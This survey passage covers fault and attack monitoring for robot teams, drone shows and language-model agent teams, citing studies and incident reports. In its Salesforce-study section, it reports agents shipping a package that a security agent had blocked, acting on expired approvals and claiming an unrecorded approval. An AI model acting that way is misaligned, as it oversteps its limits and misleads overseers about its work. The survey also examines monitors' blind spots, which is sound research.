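The robots in these experiments could be faulty, but they did not lie. Suppose a central controller plans routes for a group of robots, and each robot reports after every step whether it has carried out its part. An attacker who takes over one robot can make it leave its route and enter a forbidden area while still reporting that it has carried out its part. *HoLA Robots* (2023) calls this a plan-deviation attack.

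The proposed defence is for each robot to report which other robots it sees as well as what it has done. The controller knows the plan, so it can work out in advance which robots each one should see at each step. These planned sightings are called co-observations. The controller raises an alarm if a robot reports a failed action, does not see a robot it should have seen, or sees one that should have been elsewhere. Co-observations are meant for cases where the controller cannot trust a robot's report about itself.

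Sightings have to be frequent enough that a robot cannot leave its route and get back in between. If it is due at point A at one time and at point B t seconds later, and its top speed is v, it can visit a forbidden point Z unnoticed only if

distance(A, Z) + distance(Z, B) ≤ v × t.

In open space, the points a robot can reach between sightings at A and B form an ellipse around them. Suppose the sightings are 6 metres apart and the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second. If it has 10 seconds between sightings, it can stray up to 4 metres to the side of the route's midpoint and still arrive on time. If it has 8 seconds, it can stray only 2.6 metres. The robot could therefore reach a forbidden room 3 metres to the side of the midpoint under the first schedule but not the second.

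In *HoLA Robots*, the controller also limits what a compromised robot knows by announcing only the next part of the plan. It reveals as much as it can without giving attackers enough information to find a forbidden detour that no other robot would notice.

Each sighting requires a second robot to be nearby at the right moment, which can take up much of the robots' time. Suppose two robots work 30 metres apart, move at 1 metre per second and can recognise each other from 2 metres away. To meet once a minute, each has to travel 14 metres towards the other and 14 metres back, which takes 28 of every 60 seconds. No schedule would let them meet every 20 seconds, because the round trip is longer than that. Adding a third robot to move back and forth between them would let both workers stay where they are, and it could see each one every 52 seconds.

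*Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning* (2024) makes the same trade. Its planner treats the sightings and the limits on how far a robot can stray as constraints on the routes. These constraints can worsen the best routes or leave no valid routes. In those cases, or when the task needs better performance, the method adds redundant robots to provide the missing sightings. Bringing robots close together also makes collisions more likely, and the paper leaves collision avoidance to future work.

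A missed sighting shows that something has gone wrong but doesn't identify the cause. An attacker may control the missing robot, or a blocked corridor may have delayed it. The observer's camera may have failed, or the observer may be sending a false report. If an attacker controls both robots, each can claim to have seen the other. A schedule meant to catch attackers therefore needs sightings by robots the attacker doesn't control. It also needs some allowance for ordinary delays, though this gives a compromised robot more time to stray.

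### The drone show in Orlando

On 21 December 2024, a 500-drone light show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, went wrong seconds after take-off. Drones collided and fell, and one weighing about a kilogram hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, seriously injuring him. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, looked into it.

The drones had passed their own checks. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five at first did not accept the launch data, so the crew restarted the whole fleet. After the restart, every drone showed green except two, which the crew removed. The crew had also checked that the programming matched on all the show's computers. But at take-off, the drones did not rise in even layers, and some collided as they moved to their first positions. The operator, Sky Elements,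 later found that nobody had sent the drones the file containing their final flight paths.

WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local news report summarising the final findings, describes several other mistakes. The pilot had placed the centre of the show about 5 metres from where it should have been, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. Several paths crossed during take-off. The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update.

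The record shows drones with mismatched data, but not that the mismatch caused the collisions. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. The two drones without the update may also have been the two that the crew removed, in which case no drones flew with mismatched data.

Comparing the drones with each other would have caught only some of these mistakes:

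| Mistake | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Two drones had a different show centre | Each drone's data with the other drones' data |
| The final flight paths had not been sent | The drones' data with the ground computer's data |
| The show's centre was 5 metres off | The planned starting positions with the drones' measured positions |
| The heading was 7 degrees off | The planned heading with the layout of the site |
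| The safety boundary had a 5-metre buffer instead of 1 metre | The pilot's laptop with the company's current standard |

The misplaced centre is a real example of the error that cancels out of every formation residual, because drones that share a wrong centre are still in the right positions relative to each other. To find the mistake, the crew had to compare the plan with the drones' positions on the ground, where an error of 5 metres should have been easy to spot.

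The NTSB found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify such settings before launch. The company now requires a chief pilot or second-in-command to confirm that the crew has completed every step, and it gives crews more time to set up. Software could do some of these checks automatically, for example by preventing any drone from arming until all of them hold the same version of the show.

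A formation monitor would probably have raised an alarm when the layers rose unevenly, but by then the options were poor. After the collisions, the pilot decided that pausing the show and recalling drones in mid-air would be more dangerous than letting the rest finish, and the remaining drones landed safely.

An earlier accident in Melbourne shows that an alarm does not help if the drones carry on anyway. In July 2023, shortly after a pilot launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour, errors on the control computer showed that several were out of position, which the pilot could also see directly. According to *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), a statement from Australia's transport safety bureau, the drones still began moving automatically towards the show area. The errors became more severe, and the operator lost more than 400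 drones. If a check had failed before take-off, the drones could have stayed on the ground.

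## Robot swarms that compare each robot with its neighbours

A robot swarm consists of many simple robots with no central controller, each reacting to what it senses nearby. Nobody can specify in advance where each robot should be, so a swarm monitor, unlike the monitors for formations and scheduled meetings, has no plan to check the robots against. It can still rely on most of the robots behaving alike, which extends role similarity to the whole swarm.

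A swarm can tolerate some faults in individual robots but not others. Early researchers expected swarms to tolerate faults without monitoring, because losing one robot out of many should make little difference. In an example from Khalastchi and Kalech, a swarm spreads out to search for a survivor. The robot that finds the survivor turns on a beacon, and the others pass on how many steps away the beacon is. A robot that can't move does little harm, but one that turns on its beacon by mistake leads the whole swarm to the wrong place.

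In other tasks, an immobile robot is the greater danger, because it can hold other robots in place if they try to stay close together and treat it as healthy. *Bugs with Features* (2025) addresses this problem.

### Robots that flash together

In *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) had every robot flash its lights at regular intervals, in time with its neighbours. They took the idea from fireflies.

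In a common model of firefly synchronisation, each robot has a clock that counts up to a limit, then returns to zero as the robot flashes. A robot that sees a neighbour flash moves its own clock forward slightly. Suppose robots A and B have clocks that run for 10 seconds, and each flash they see advances their clock by a tenth of its current value. B flashes when A's clock is at 8 seconds, which moves A's clock to 8.8, so A flashes 1.2 seconds after B instead of 2. A flashes 0.45 seconds after B's second flash, and from B's third flash onward they flash together.

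Once the swarm is flashing in time, a robot that stays dark has presumably failed. Its neighbours can notice this without knowing what task it was doing, but only when its next flash is due. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on real robots and in simulation, and report that it detected failed robots correctly and in good time. Swarms with a simulated ability to repair themselves survived relatively high failure rates. According to Khalastchi and Kalech, moving robots synchronised faster than stationary ones, and dense swarms synchronised more slowly than sparse ones.

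The method misses any fault that leaves the lights working. A robot with failed motors can keep flashing in time with its neighbours while it holds them in place. Christensen proposed that robots detect their own less serious faults and signal them to the others, which makes the method depend on a per-agent check for any fault short of total failure.

### Common and rare behaviour

Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, compared what robots do instead of whether they are alive. Each robot watches the neighbours within a metre of it and answers six yes-or-no questions about each one:

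| Feature | The answer is "yes" if the robot |
|---|---|
| 1 | had a neighbour within 15 cm for most of the last 10 seconds |
| 2 | had a neighbour 15 to 30 cm away for most of the last 10 seconds |
| 3 | covered more than 15% of the distance possible in 10 seconds |
| 4 | changes direction while moving more than 5% of the time |
| 5 | does so more than 5% of the time when other robots are near |
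| 6 | does so more than 5% of the time when no other robots are near |

The six answers form a behaviour vector with 2⁶ = 64 possible values. Sensors are noisy, so robots exchange their answers and take a majority vote on each feature. The last three features use a measure of turning that the observed robot reports about itself, so they are not independent evidence about that robot.

Each robot then decides which vectors are normal, using a model of how the immune system avoids attacking the body's own cells. Effector cells promote an attack and regulatory cells suppress it. Both kinds multiply by binding to cells that display a vector, and the number of these cells depends on how many neighbours show that vector. A regulatory cell can multiply only if an effector cell is bound to the same display cell. When a vector is rare, effector cells come to outnumber regulatory cells, and the robot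 classes the vector as abnormal. Regulatory cells can outnumber effector cells when the vector is common, and the robot then tolerates it. Cells also bind weakly to similar vectors, so the robot tolerates small departures from common behaviour more easily than large ones.

A robot's neighbours collect results on it for 9 seconds and then spend 1 second voting, so a single result isn't enough to judge the robot faulty. If a robot receives more than five votes on a neighbour, it records the outcome and passes it on through the swarm.

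Tarapore and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated e-pucks, robots 7.5 cm across, in an arena 3 metres square. Only one robot had a fault. The researchers ran each combination of seven faults and five tasks 20 times, for ten minutes per run. The tasks were gathering, spreading out, flocking, heading for a landmark and foraging.

In the first four tasks, the swarm identified the faulty robot an average of 89% of the time when one or both of its wheels had stopped, or when its proximity sensors were stuck at their maximum or gave random readings. The average was 55% when the proximity sensors were stuck at zero and 32% when the sensor that locates other robots had errors. In foraging, the swarm identified the faulty robot 84% of the time for six of the faults, but only 1% of the time for errors in the locating sensor.

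Detection took 51 seconds on average in a preliminary test with synchronised clocks. That delay would take up 9% of a ten-minute run, so 89% is close to the best possible figure. When the robots' clocks were out of step by several seconds, the delay rose to 127 seconds.

In separate runs with no faults, the swarm correctly treated robots as normal 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. The figure for foraging was 98%, so an average of 0.4 of the 20 robots were wrongly flagged at any moment. In two flocking runs, the swarm flagged working robots whose behaviour was unusual only because they had started far from the others and took up to two minutes to find the flock.

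Most of the missed faults had little effect on behaviour. Foraging robots don't use the locating sensor while they search or return home, so a robot with a broken one behaves like the rest until it needs the sensor. In other cases, healthy robots compensated for the fault. A robot that couldn't sense obstacles joined a group without trouble because its neighbours moved out of its way, much as the second box-pushing robot slowed down to match the first. Tarapore and colleagues suggest that each robot also compare its own behaviour vector with the one its neighbours report for it, which could expose such faults.

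### One robot stuck, then six

Suppose ten robots are driving around an arena, and a monitor flags a robot if fewer than half of the ten behave as it does. A robot with a jammed wheel turns on the spot. The table compares this majority rule with a written rule that every robot must keep travelling.

| Situation | Travelling | Turning | Majority rule flags | Written rule flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
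| One robot is stuck turning | 9 | 1 | the stuck robot | the stuck robot |
| All ten turn to scan the area | 0 | 10 | none | all ten, wrongly |
| All should be scanning, but one is still travelling | 1 | 9 | the one travelling | the nine scanning, wrongly |
| Six robots are stuck turning | 4 | 6 | the four healthy robots, wrongly | the six stuck robots |

The majority rule needs no new instructions when the task changes, while someone would have to rewrite the written rule. But when six of the ten robots are stuck, the majority rule misses all six faults and flags all four healthy robots as faulty. The immune model would probably miss the six faults too, but it might classify the four healthy robots as normal, because a behaviour doesn't need an outright majority to count as common.

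Experiments by Tarapore and colleagues support the first half of this comparison. Whole swarms switched from one task to another and back, for example from gathering to spreading out. False alarms averaged no more than 1%, whether the robots switched together or one at a time at intervals of up to 25 seconds. The first robot to switch was briefly the only one doing the new task, but others had begun to join it well before the usual detection delay was over. In another test, where the researchers removed everything there was to forage, false alarms rose to 3% while the robots adjusted.

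They did not test the second half, because only one robot in 20 was ever faulty. Independent faults would rarely produce a faulty majority. If each of ten robots independently has a 10% chance of being stuck, six or more will be stuck at once in about one in 7,000 cases. A shared cause makes a faulty majority far more likely. Mud can jam every robot's wheels, and a bad software update can affect the whole swarm, just as copies of one language model can make the same error. A formation residual similarly fails to detect drift that every robot shares.

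Faulty robots can also be the majority in one area even if most of the swarm is working. Each e-puck can only detect robots within a metre of it, so a few stuck robots in one corner could outnumber the healthy ones there.

### Diagnosis that remembers earlier faults

*Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that detects faults by comparing a robot's description of its own behaviour with one neighbour's description of it, so no majority is needed. Both descriptions use six yes-or-no features, including whether the robot is moving fast and whether it is turning. The robot works out its own movement from the commands it sends to its motors, while the neighbour measures that movement from outside. If a wheel jams while the robot is trying to drive forwards, the robot describes itself as moving fast, but the neighbour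 describes it as turning on the spot. The neighbour declares a fault when the two descriptions disagree in at least 26 of 29 consecutive time steps.

The neighbour then approaches the robot and gives it up to six tests, starting with the most disabling faults:

1. It orders the robot to stop. If the robot doesn't respond and keeps moving, its software has frozen.
2. If the robot doesn't respond and is stationary, it has lost power.
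3. If the robot can't sense the neighbour beside it, its sensors have failed.
4. If the robot can't spin on each wheel in turn, a motor has failed.
5. If the robot curves when told to drive straight, a motor has partly failed.
6. If the robot loses track of the neighbour during a full turn, its sensors have partly failed.

The order of the tests matters because a robot without power would also fail the motor tests. If a robot passes all six tests, the alarm is treated as false and the robot goes back to work.

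After a diagnosis, the robot gets a simulated repair (a restart with fresh power, new sensors or new motors). If the two accounts then agree, the neighbour stores the pattern of disagreement and the diagnosis and shares both with the swarm. When another fault occurs, the assessing robot calculates the correlation between the new pattern and each stored one. If the highest correlation is above 0.56, it tries the repair that worked for that stored pattern, which can make the tests unnecessary.

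O'Keeffe and colleagues simulated swarms of 10 to 160 marXbots, which are robots 17 cm across. They introduced all six faults at random, with up to half the swarm faulty at once. The figures are medians from 100 runs, each lasting a simulated hour. The delays are calculated on the assumption that an hour has 36,000 time steps.

| Robots | Average detection delay | Faults diagnosed from memory | Failed attempts to diagnose from memory | Robots shut down as beyond repair |
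|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 seconds | 68% | 4% | 0 |
| 40 | 57 seconds | 76% | 3% | 0 |
| 90 | 47 seconds | 76% | 4% | 0 |
| 160 | 59 seconds | 74% | 5% | 1 |

A ten-robot swarm detected 30 faults in a typical run. When it started with the memory of an earlier swarm, it diagnosed 93% of faults from memory, compared with 68% otherwise, even though the earlier swarm had worked in an arena without obstacles. The results show that the memory works, but the published measures don't include how often healthy robots were suspected of faults, so they don't show how many unnecessary tests the method would cause.

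O'Keeffe and colleagues also had ten robots move towards a light as a group. With one to five faulty robots, the group usually did worse than a healthy one, and diagnosing the faults greatly improved its performance. Partial sensor failure was an exception, because robots that couldn't see behind them pressed ahead instead of turning back towards the group. The others followed, so the group sometimes reached the light sooner than a healthy one. Abnormal behaviour can therefore come from a real fault and still help the team.

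The method depends on reliable communication, and the experiments gave each robot only one fault at a time. O'Keeffe and colleagues knew of no swarm robot that could carry out the repairs. They also warn that some faults may arise from the interaction between robots, in which case replacing a part of either robot would not help.

### Written and learned expectations

Swarm designers can also specify how a robot should behave. In a design by Millard, described by O'Keeffe and colleagues, each robot simulates its neighbours and compares their real behaviour with the simulation. This can detect a fault that every robot shares, but it requires a detailed model of correct behaviour before the mission starts. Tarapore and colleagues argue that such models don't suit robots whose behaviour changes as they adapt.

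| Expectation | What designers supply in advance | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot flashes in time | The rule for flashing | Any that leave the lights working |
| Most robots behave alike | The features to compare | Those that most robots share or that don't yet affect behaviour |
| A robot's account matches its neighbour's | The features, tests and repairs | Those that both accounts describe in the same way, such as a program that sends the robot to the wrong place |
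| A robot behaves as its model predicts | A model of the robot, its program and its surroundings | Those that the model also contains or that fall within its margin of error |

Even a learned expectation depends partly on human choices. Tarapore and colleagues chose the six features and their thresholds, so the method cannot detect a fault that changes none of the six resulting values, however rare the fault is.

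Wear makes the choice harder because it affects every robot. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe (2024) points out that a swarm whose robots are slowly failing may not have a healthy majority. The longer worn robots stay in service, the more they distort the swarm's model of normal behaviour, and the harder it becomes to detect the next worn robot.

His solution combines comparison with neighbours and a library of known faults. Each robot stores five-second recordings of its own behaviour, such as its speed and power use, and keeps a level of suspicion x for each. With m for the similarity between a recording and some other behaviour, the level changes at the rate

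m(own recent behaviour) × (1 + k₁ × m(closest known fault)) − k₂ × Σ m(each neighbour's behaviour) − k₃.

The robot declares a fault when x passes a threshold. Suppose m is 1 for the same behaviour and 0 for different behaviour, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are 3, 0.5 and 0.1. For the ten robots in the arena, the rates are:

| Robot | Without a library | With "stuck turning" in the library |
|---|---|---|
| The only one stuck | 1 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 4 − 0 − 0.1 = 3.9 |
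| One of six stuck | 1 − 2.5 − 0.1 = −1.6 | 4 − 2.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 |
| One of four healthy | 1 − 1.5 − 0.1 = −0.6 | 1 − 1.5 − 0.1 = −0.6 |
| One of ten stuck | 1 − 4.5 − 0.1 = −3.6 | 4 − 4.5 − 0.1 = −0.6 |

With these values, the library lets the swarm detect six stuck robots without flagging the healthy ones, but the swarm cannot detect ten. The library also brings back a weakness of written rules, because a swarm that turned on the spot for a good reason would now look more suspicious.

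One of O'Keeffe's measurements can only be made between robots. A robot cannot detect that its own signal has become weak, so the method checks for cases where the robot can sense a neighbour but the neighbour can't sense the robot.

O'Keeffe tested the method on up to 20 simulated TurtleBot3 robots that foraged while their motors and sensors wore out. In preliminary runs, the best time to service a robot was when a part had fallen to 70% to 80% of its original condition. Earlier servicing interrupted the work too often, and below about 30% some robots could not get back to base. With the detection method, swarms averaged between 70% and 97% of their performance in perfect conditions, depending on the experiment.

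### From simulation to physical robots

Most of these figures come from simulations. In *A survey of modern exogenous fault detection and diagnosis methods*, Graham Miller and Gandhi (2019) called for more tests on real swarms and for systems that combine detection, diagnosis and recovery. In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019) reported that seven physical robots using their method reliably detected sensor and motor faults in each other during three tasks, even when the swarm changed its behaviour partway through. This test shows that the method can cope with real sensors, but seven robots are too few to show how it performs in a large swarm.

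The earlier methods handle intermittent faults poorly, because a fault that comes and goes may disappear before a 9-second vote is complete. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) has robots set up backup communication paths in advance and compare the information that arrives by different routes. A robot can decide whether there is a fault from a single comparison, by calculating how much more likely the difference would be with a fault than without one. Suppose two reports of a robot's position differ by 0.5 metres, and such differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres when the network is healthy and 1 metre when it is faulty. The difference is then more than 20,000 times as likely with a fault. The robots route messages around the problem until it clears. In tests where the robots had to settle into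 a formation, the method detected faults with high accuracy and few false alarms, and the robots reached the formation despite the faults.

*Bugs with Features* removes the need for messages. As it travels, each robot estimates its neighbours' speeds from how they move across its field of view, and can mark a neighbour as faulty if it is too slow. The check compares each neighbour's speed with a normal speed, not with the speed of the other neighbours, so it could still flag the stopped robots if six out of ten had stopped. It would also flag robots that had stopped on purpose, unless someone had told the swarm to expect it.

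## What goes wrong between language-model agents

A team of language-model agents usually has a plan and assigned roles, so a designer can specify more about how its members should relate to each other than in a swarm. Whether this is worth doing depends on how many of the team's failures involve a broken relationship. Researchers have tried to find out by reading traces of failed runs and sorting the failures into types.

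The best-known list of failure modes is MAST, which has 14. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks for building teams of agents, including ChatDev, in which the agents play the staff of a small software company. Human annotators using the list agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The language model that labelled the traces at scale agreed somewhat less with the humans (0.77).

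Flaws in the system's design made up 44% of the labelled failures, misalignment between agents 32% and poor verification 24%. The most common mode in the misalignment group, at 13.2% of all labelled failures, is an agent acting against its own reasoning. This involves only one agent, and excluding it leaves 19% for failures between agents. Some verification failures may also belong there, because a team finishing before anyone has checked the work can be a broken role dependency.

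Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, searched the traces that MAST labels as misalignment between agents for cases in which one agent failed to take account of what another knew or intended. Of 423 traces with this label in one part of the data, 258 came from a set-up in which an assistant solves maths problems and the other agent only runs its code, so there was no real teammate to misunderstand. Of 242 traces from other frameworks, only 39 clearly contained such a failure. This is probably an underestimate, because each trace also had to show what the agent should have done instead.

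MAST's traces come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and its percentages don't show which failure modes do the most damage. Repeating a step is the most common, at 15.7%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's list of failure modes to newer models and found that repetition was common even in successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, repetition appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, while incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones.

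### Failed debates compared with successful ones

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison for debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds before the group settles on one. The tasks included medical and financial questions, ethical judgements and programming. They collected 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer, and compared them with 500 that ended with a right one. The table shows how many debates contained each type of error.

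| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persists | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and unsuccessful debates, and 91% of the successful debates contained at least one error of some kind. The successful groups were better at correcting their mistakes.

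Part of the difference may come from the labelling. A language model labelled the successful debates without knowing how they had ended, but the labels for the failed ones came from summaries of what had gone wrong. Quick agreement is also easier to call "premature" in hindsight, because a group that quickly agrees on the right answer looks efficient. But a general tendency to find more fault with failed debates should also have raised the figure for reasoning, and it didn't.

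The debating agents were open-weight models ranging from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS with 120 billion. Stronger models may make a different mix of errors. The study also leaves out teams that work mainly through shared files and tools.

Checking whether agents' answers match in a debate does not reveal premature consensus, so a monitor has to look at how the agents came to agree. Pitre and colleagues trained a small model to predict premature consensus one round ahead from the pattern of answers, such as who disagreed and who changed their mind, without reading the messages. In a test on 304 debates, 60% of its warnings were correct and it caught 69% of the cases. A rule that warned whenever the agents disagreed caught 97% of cases, but only 45% of its warnings were correct. This is hardly better than warning in every debate, since about 44% of the debates had the problem.

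### Agents that work for different people

Agents in a debate share a goal, but *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a Salesforce study by Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), examines agents that act for different people or organisations, called principals. One agent might be buying software from another. Each agent had private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by sending messages. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios and lists 20 failure modes. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much stronger than those in the debates.

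Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. In a dispute over a misdelivered parcel, the seller's agent told the payment platform's agent that the parcel's destination matched the buyer's postcode, but the seller's own record listed a different postcode. The platform's agent accepted the claim and held the money when it should have refunded the buyer.

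Agents also filed records that contradicted each other. After a simulated security breach, the incident commander's agent recorded the cause as a fault in a content-delivery service, while the forensics agent recorded it as the misuse of an access token. Each record was valid on its own, but comparing the causes would have revealed the conflict.

In another incident, an analyst agent told the lead agent that the lead had isolated the wrong machine, but the lead refused to change its decision. The analyst then entered the wrong machine in its own form and named the right one only in the accompanying text. Because the two agents' forms matched, a monitor would have had to compare the isolated machine with the one in the evidence to detect the error.

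In other failures, agents broke a dependency between roles. A security agent blocked a malicious package, but the release engineer's agent shipped it anyway. Some agents acted on expired approvals, and one reported getting an approval when none was on record.

A few agents did check a relationship themselves. In one negotiation, the buyer's agent read the terms back to the seller's agent before either filed them, so that their copies would match line by line.

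These results show what can go wrong but don't establish how often it does. Software agents did much of the labelling, and some scenarios gave an agent private instructions to hide the truth. The researchers could also read every agent's log, whereas in real use a buyer's and a seller's logs would belong to different companies, and a monitor might have access to only one.

### Code that works alone and fails together

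Programming gives the clearest evidence, because researchers can test each agent's work separately and then combined. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to the same program and could message each other. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features.

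Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same lines and Git, the standard tool for combining code, cannot reconcile the changes. But the messages did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner were not carrying it out. In 32%, an agent did not do what it promised, and in 26% communication broke down. The agents worked in separate copies of the program, so neither could check the other's promises. Khatua and colleagues recommend commitments that a partner can verify, such as pasting the exact definition of a new function into a message.

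*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on two kinds of task pair. In a contradictory pair, the tasks change the same code in ways that clash, although one solution can satisfy both. For example, one task is to sort a list without regard to capital letters, and the other is to add an option to sort it in reverse. In a complementary pair, the two agents write different pieces of code that have to work together. The table gives the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8.

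| How the agents worked | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent did both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents took turns, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| In parallel, each told that the other existed | 26% | 60% |
| In parallel, with the best message system | 32% | 77% |
| In parallel, with messages and the other's instructions | 56% | 83% |

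Even when each parallel agent could run the tests for its own task while it worked, the pair succeeded on only 38% of contradictory tasks, compared with 98% for a single agent that had the tests for both tasks.

In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed both sets. Git reported a merge conflict in 98% of these cases, so a merge, which is a simple relationship check, would have caught nearly all of them. Merging was much less useful for complementary tasks. In 53% of the failures on those tasks, the code merged cleanly, but the two halves did not match in a name, a function's inputs or the format of the data passed between them.

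When agents took turns editing code, those that could see the history of earlier edits overwrote their partner's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% for those that saw only the current code. They often treated their partner's edits as failed attempts at their own task.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a failure that is harder to spot. One agent speeds up a shop's software by keeping copies of prices in a cache, and changes the update function so that it deletes the old copy whenever a price changes. A second agent adds a way to update many prices at once, which doesn't touch the cache. Each change works alone and the two merge cleanly, but customers see old prices after a bulk update. The first agent's change created a new rule, that every update must clear the cache, and the second agent had no way of knowing it.

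To count such failures, Xia and colleagues ran the same tests on each agent's code separately and on the combined code, and counted only the tests that passed separately but failed on the combined code. They ran two experiments on code from the Django web framework. In the first, agents repeated pairs of changes that human developers had already made, and only one of 834 runs contained such a failure. In the second, Xia and colleagues deliberately changed a function that the agent's code had to use, and 97% of 108 runs failed. A short, accurate message about the change prevented the failure in 82% of runs.

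The two results differ so much because the human developers had already reviewed their changes and made them compatible. Nobody yet knows how often parallel agents cause such failures in everyday work. Careless measurement can exaggerate the number. Xia and colleagues first found many more failures in the Django history, but they had tested each agent's code only on its own task's tests and the combined code on both tasks' tests, so some of the failures they counted as new had existed before the code was combined.

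### Which failures a written relationship could expose

A written relationship can expose a failure if someone could tell from the log that the rule was broken, without knowing the right answer to the task. The table applies this standard to MAST's failure modes.

| Failure mode | Share | Could a written relationship expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task's instructions | 11.8% | No, the work has to be compared with the task |
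| Disobeys its role | 1.5% | Yes, if it takes an action reserved for another role |
| Repeats a step | 15.7% | No, but a per-agent check could |
| Loses track of the conversation | 2.8% | No, the fault is in one agent's memory |
| Doesn't know when to stop | 12.4% | No, but a per-agent limit could |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | No, but a per-agent check could |
| Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | No, the log doesn't show that it needed to ask |
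| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | No, the whole team can drift together |
| Withholds information | 0.9% | Partly, if a rule lists what it must pass on |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Yes, if every comment needs a recorded response |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | No, only one agent is involved |
| Finishes too early | 6.2% | Yes, if finishing needs another agent's approval |
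| Skips verification or does only part of it | 8.2% | Partly, because only a missing check would show |
| Verifies incorrectly | 9.1% | No, because an approval is on record |

The modes marked "yes" make up about 10% of the labelled failures, and those marked "partly" make up another 9%. Checking written relationships might therefore reveal between a tenth and a fifth of the failures in MAST.

This rough estimate is based on the definitions of the modes, and nobody has tested it by running such rules on the traces. The classification is most reliable for rules about recorded events, such as approvals, and least reliable for "ignores another agent's input", because an agent can acknowledge a comment and still ignore it. The percentages are less certain than the classification because they depend on a language model's labels. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models can disagree about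 the detailed cause of a failure even when they judge the same output.

The proportion also depends on the kind of work the team does. In the complementary programming tasks, a single rule that interfaces must match could have exposed the 53% of failures in which the two halves disagreed on a name, an input or the data format. In the Salesforce study, written rules could have exposed the contradictory records, the expired approvals and the blocked package.

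Other failures in these studies break no obvious relationship between the agents. When agents agree too early, for example, their answers still match. Of 175 valid contracts that Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents negotiated, 73 matched on both sides but left out terms that could have made one party better off without making the other worse off. The cache failure is an intermediate case, because a rule about clearing the cache would have caught it, but no such rule existed when the two agents started work.

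### A pipeline of five agents

The following example shows what such rules look like in practice. A planner writes a plan for an online shop, two coders write the code, a reviewer approves it and a deployer puts it on the live site. The harness records every action. Four relationships have to hold, and each one becomes a test on the log:

- Both coders must work from the same version of the plan (a joint plan). If p(X) is the version that coder X cites, the test is p(A) = p(B).
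- Their interfaces must match. If one coder's code uses a function that the other wrote, both must give it the same name, inputs and type of output.
- Each file must have only one writer (mutual exclusion). If W(X) is the set of files that coder X has changed, the test is W(A) ∩ W(B) = ∅.
- The deployed version of the code must be the approved version (a role dependency). Git gives every saved version, or commit, its own identifier, so the test is whether the two identifiers are equal and the approval came first.

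In this log, coder A writes the function `total`, which adds up an order, and coder B writes the receipt that displays the result.

| Time | Agent | Action | The agent's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Planner | Publishes plan 1, in which `total` returns dollars | Plan covers every requirement: pass |
| 10:02 | Coder B | Starts work, citing plan 1 | – |
| 10:05 | Planner | Publishes plan 2, in which `total` returns cents | Plan covers every requirement: pass |
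| 10:06 | Coder A | Starts work, citing plan 2 | – |
| 10:20 | Coder A | Saves `total.py` as commit c1 | Its tests: pass |
| 10:25 | Coder B | Adds `receipt.py` in commit c2 | Its tests, with a stand-in for `total`: pass |
| 10:30 | Reviewer | Approves c2 | No errors found in either file: pass |
| 10:34 | Coder B | Changes `receipt.py` in commit c3 | Its tests: pass |
| 10:36 | Deployer | Deploys c3 | Code builds and the site loads: pass |

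Every agent has passed its own check, but a customer who spends $30 gets a receipt for $3,000. The tests on the log give these results:

| Test | Evidence in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same plan | A cites plan 2, B cites plan 1 | fail |
| Matching interfaces | Both treat `total` as a function that returns a number | pass |
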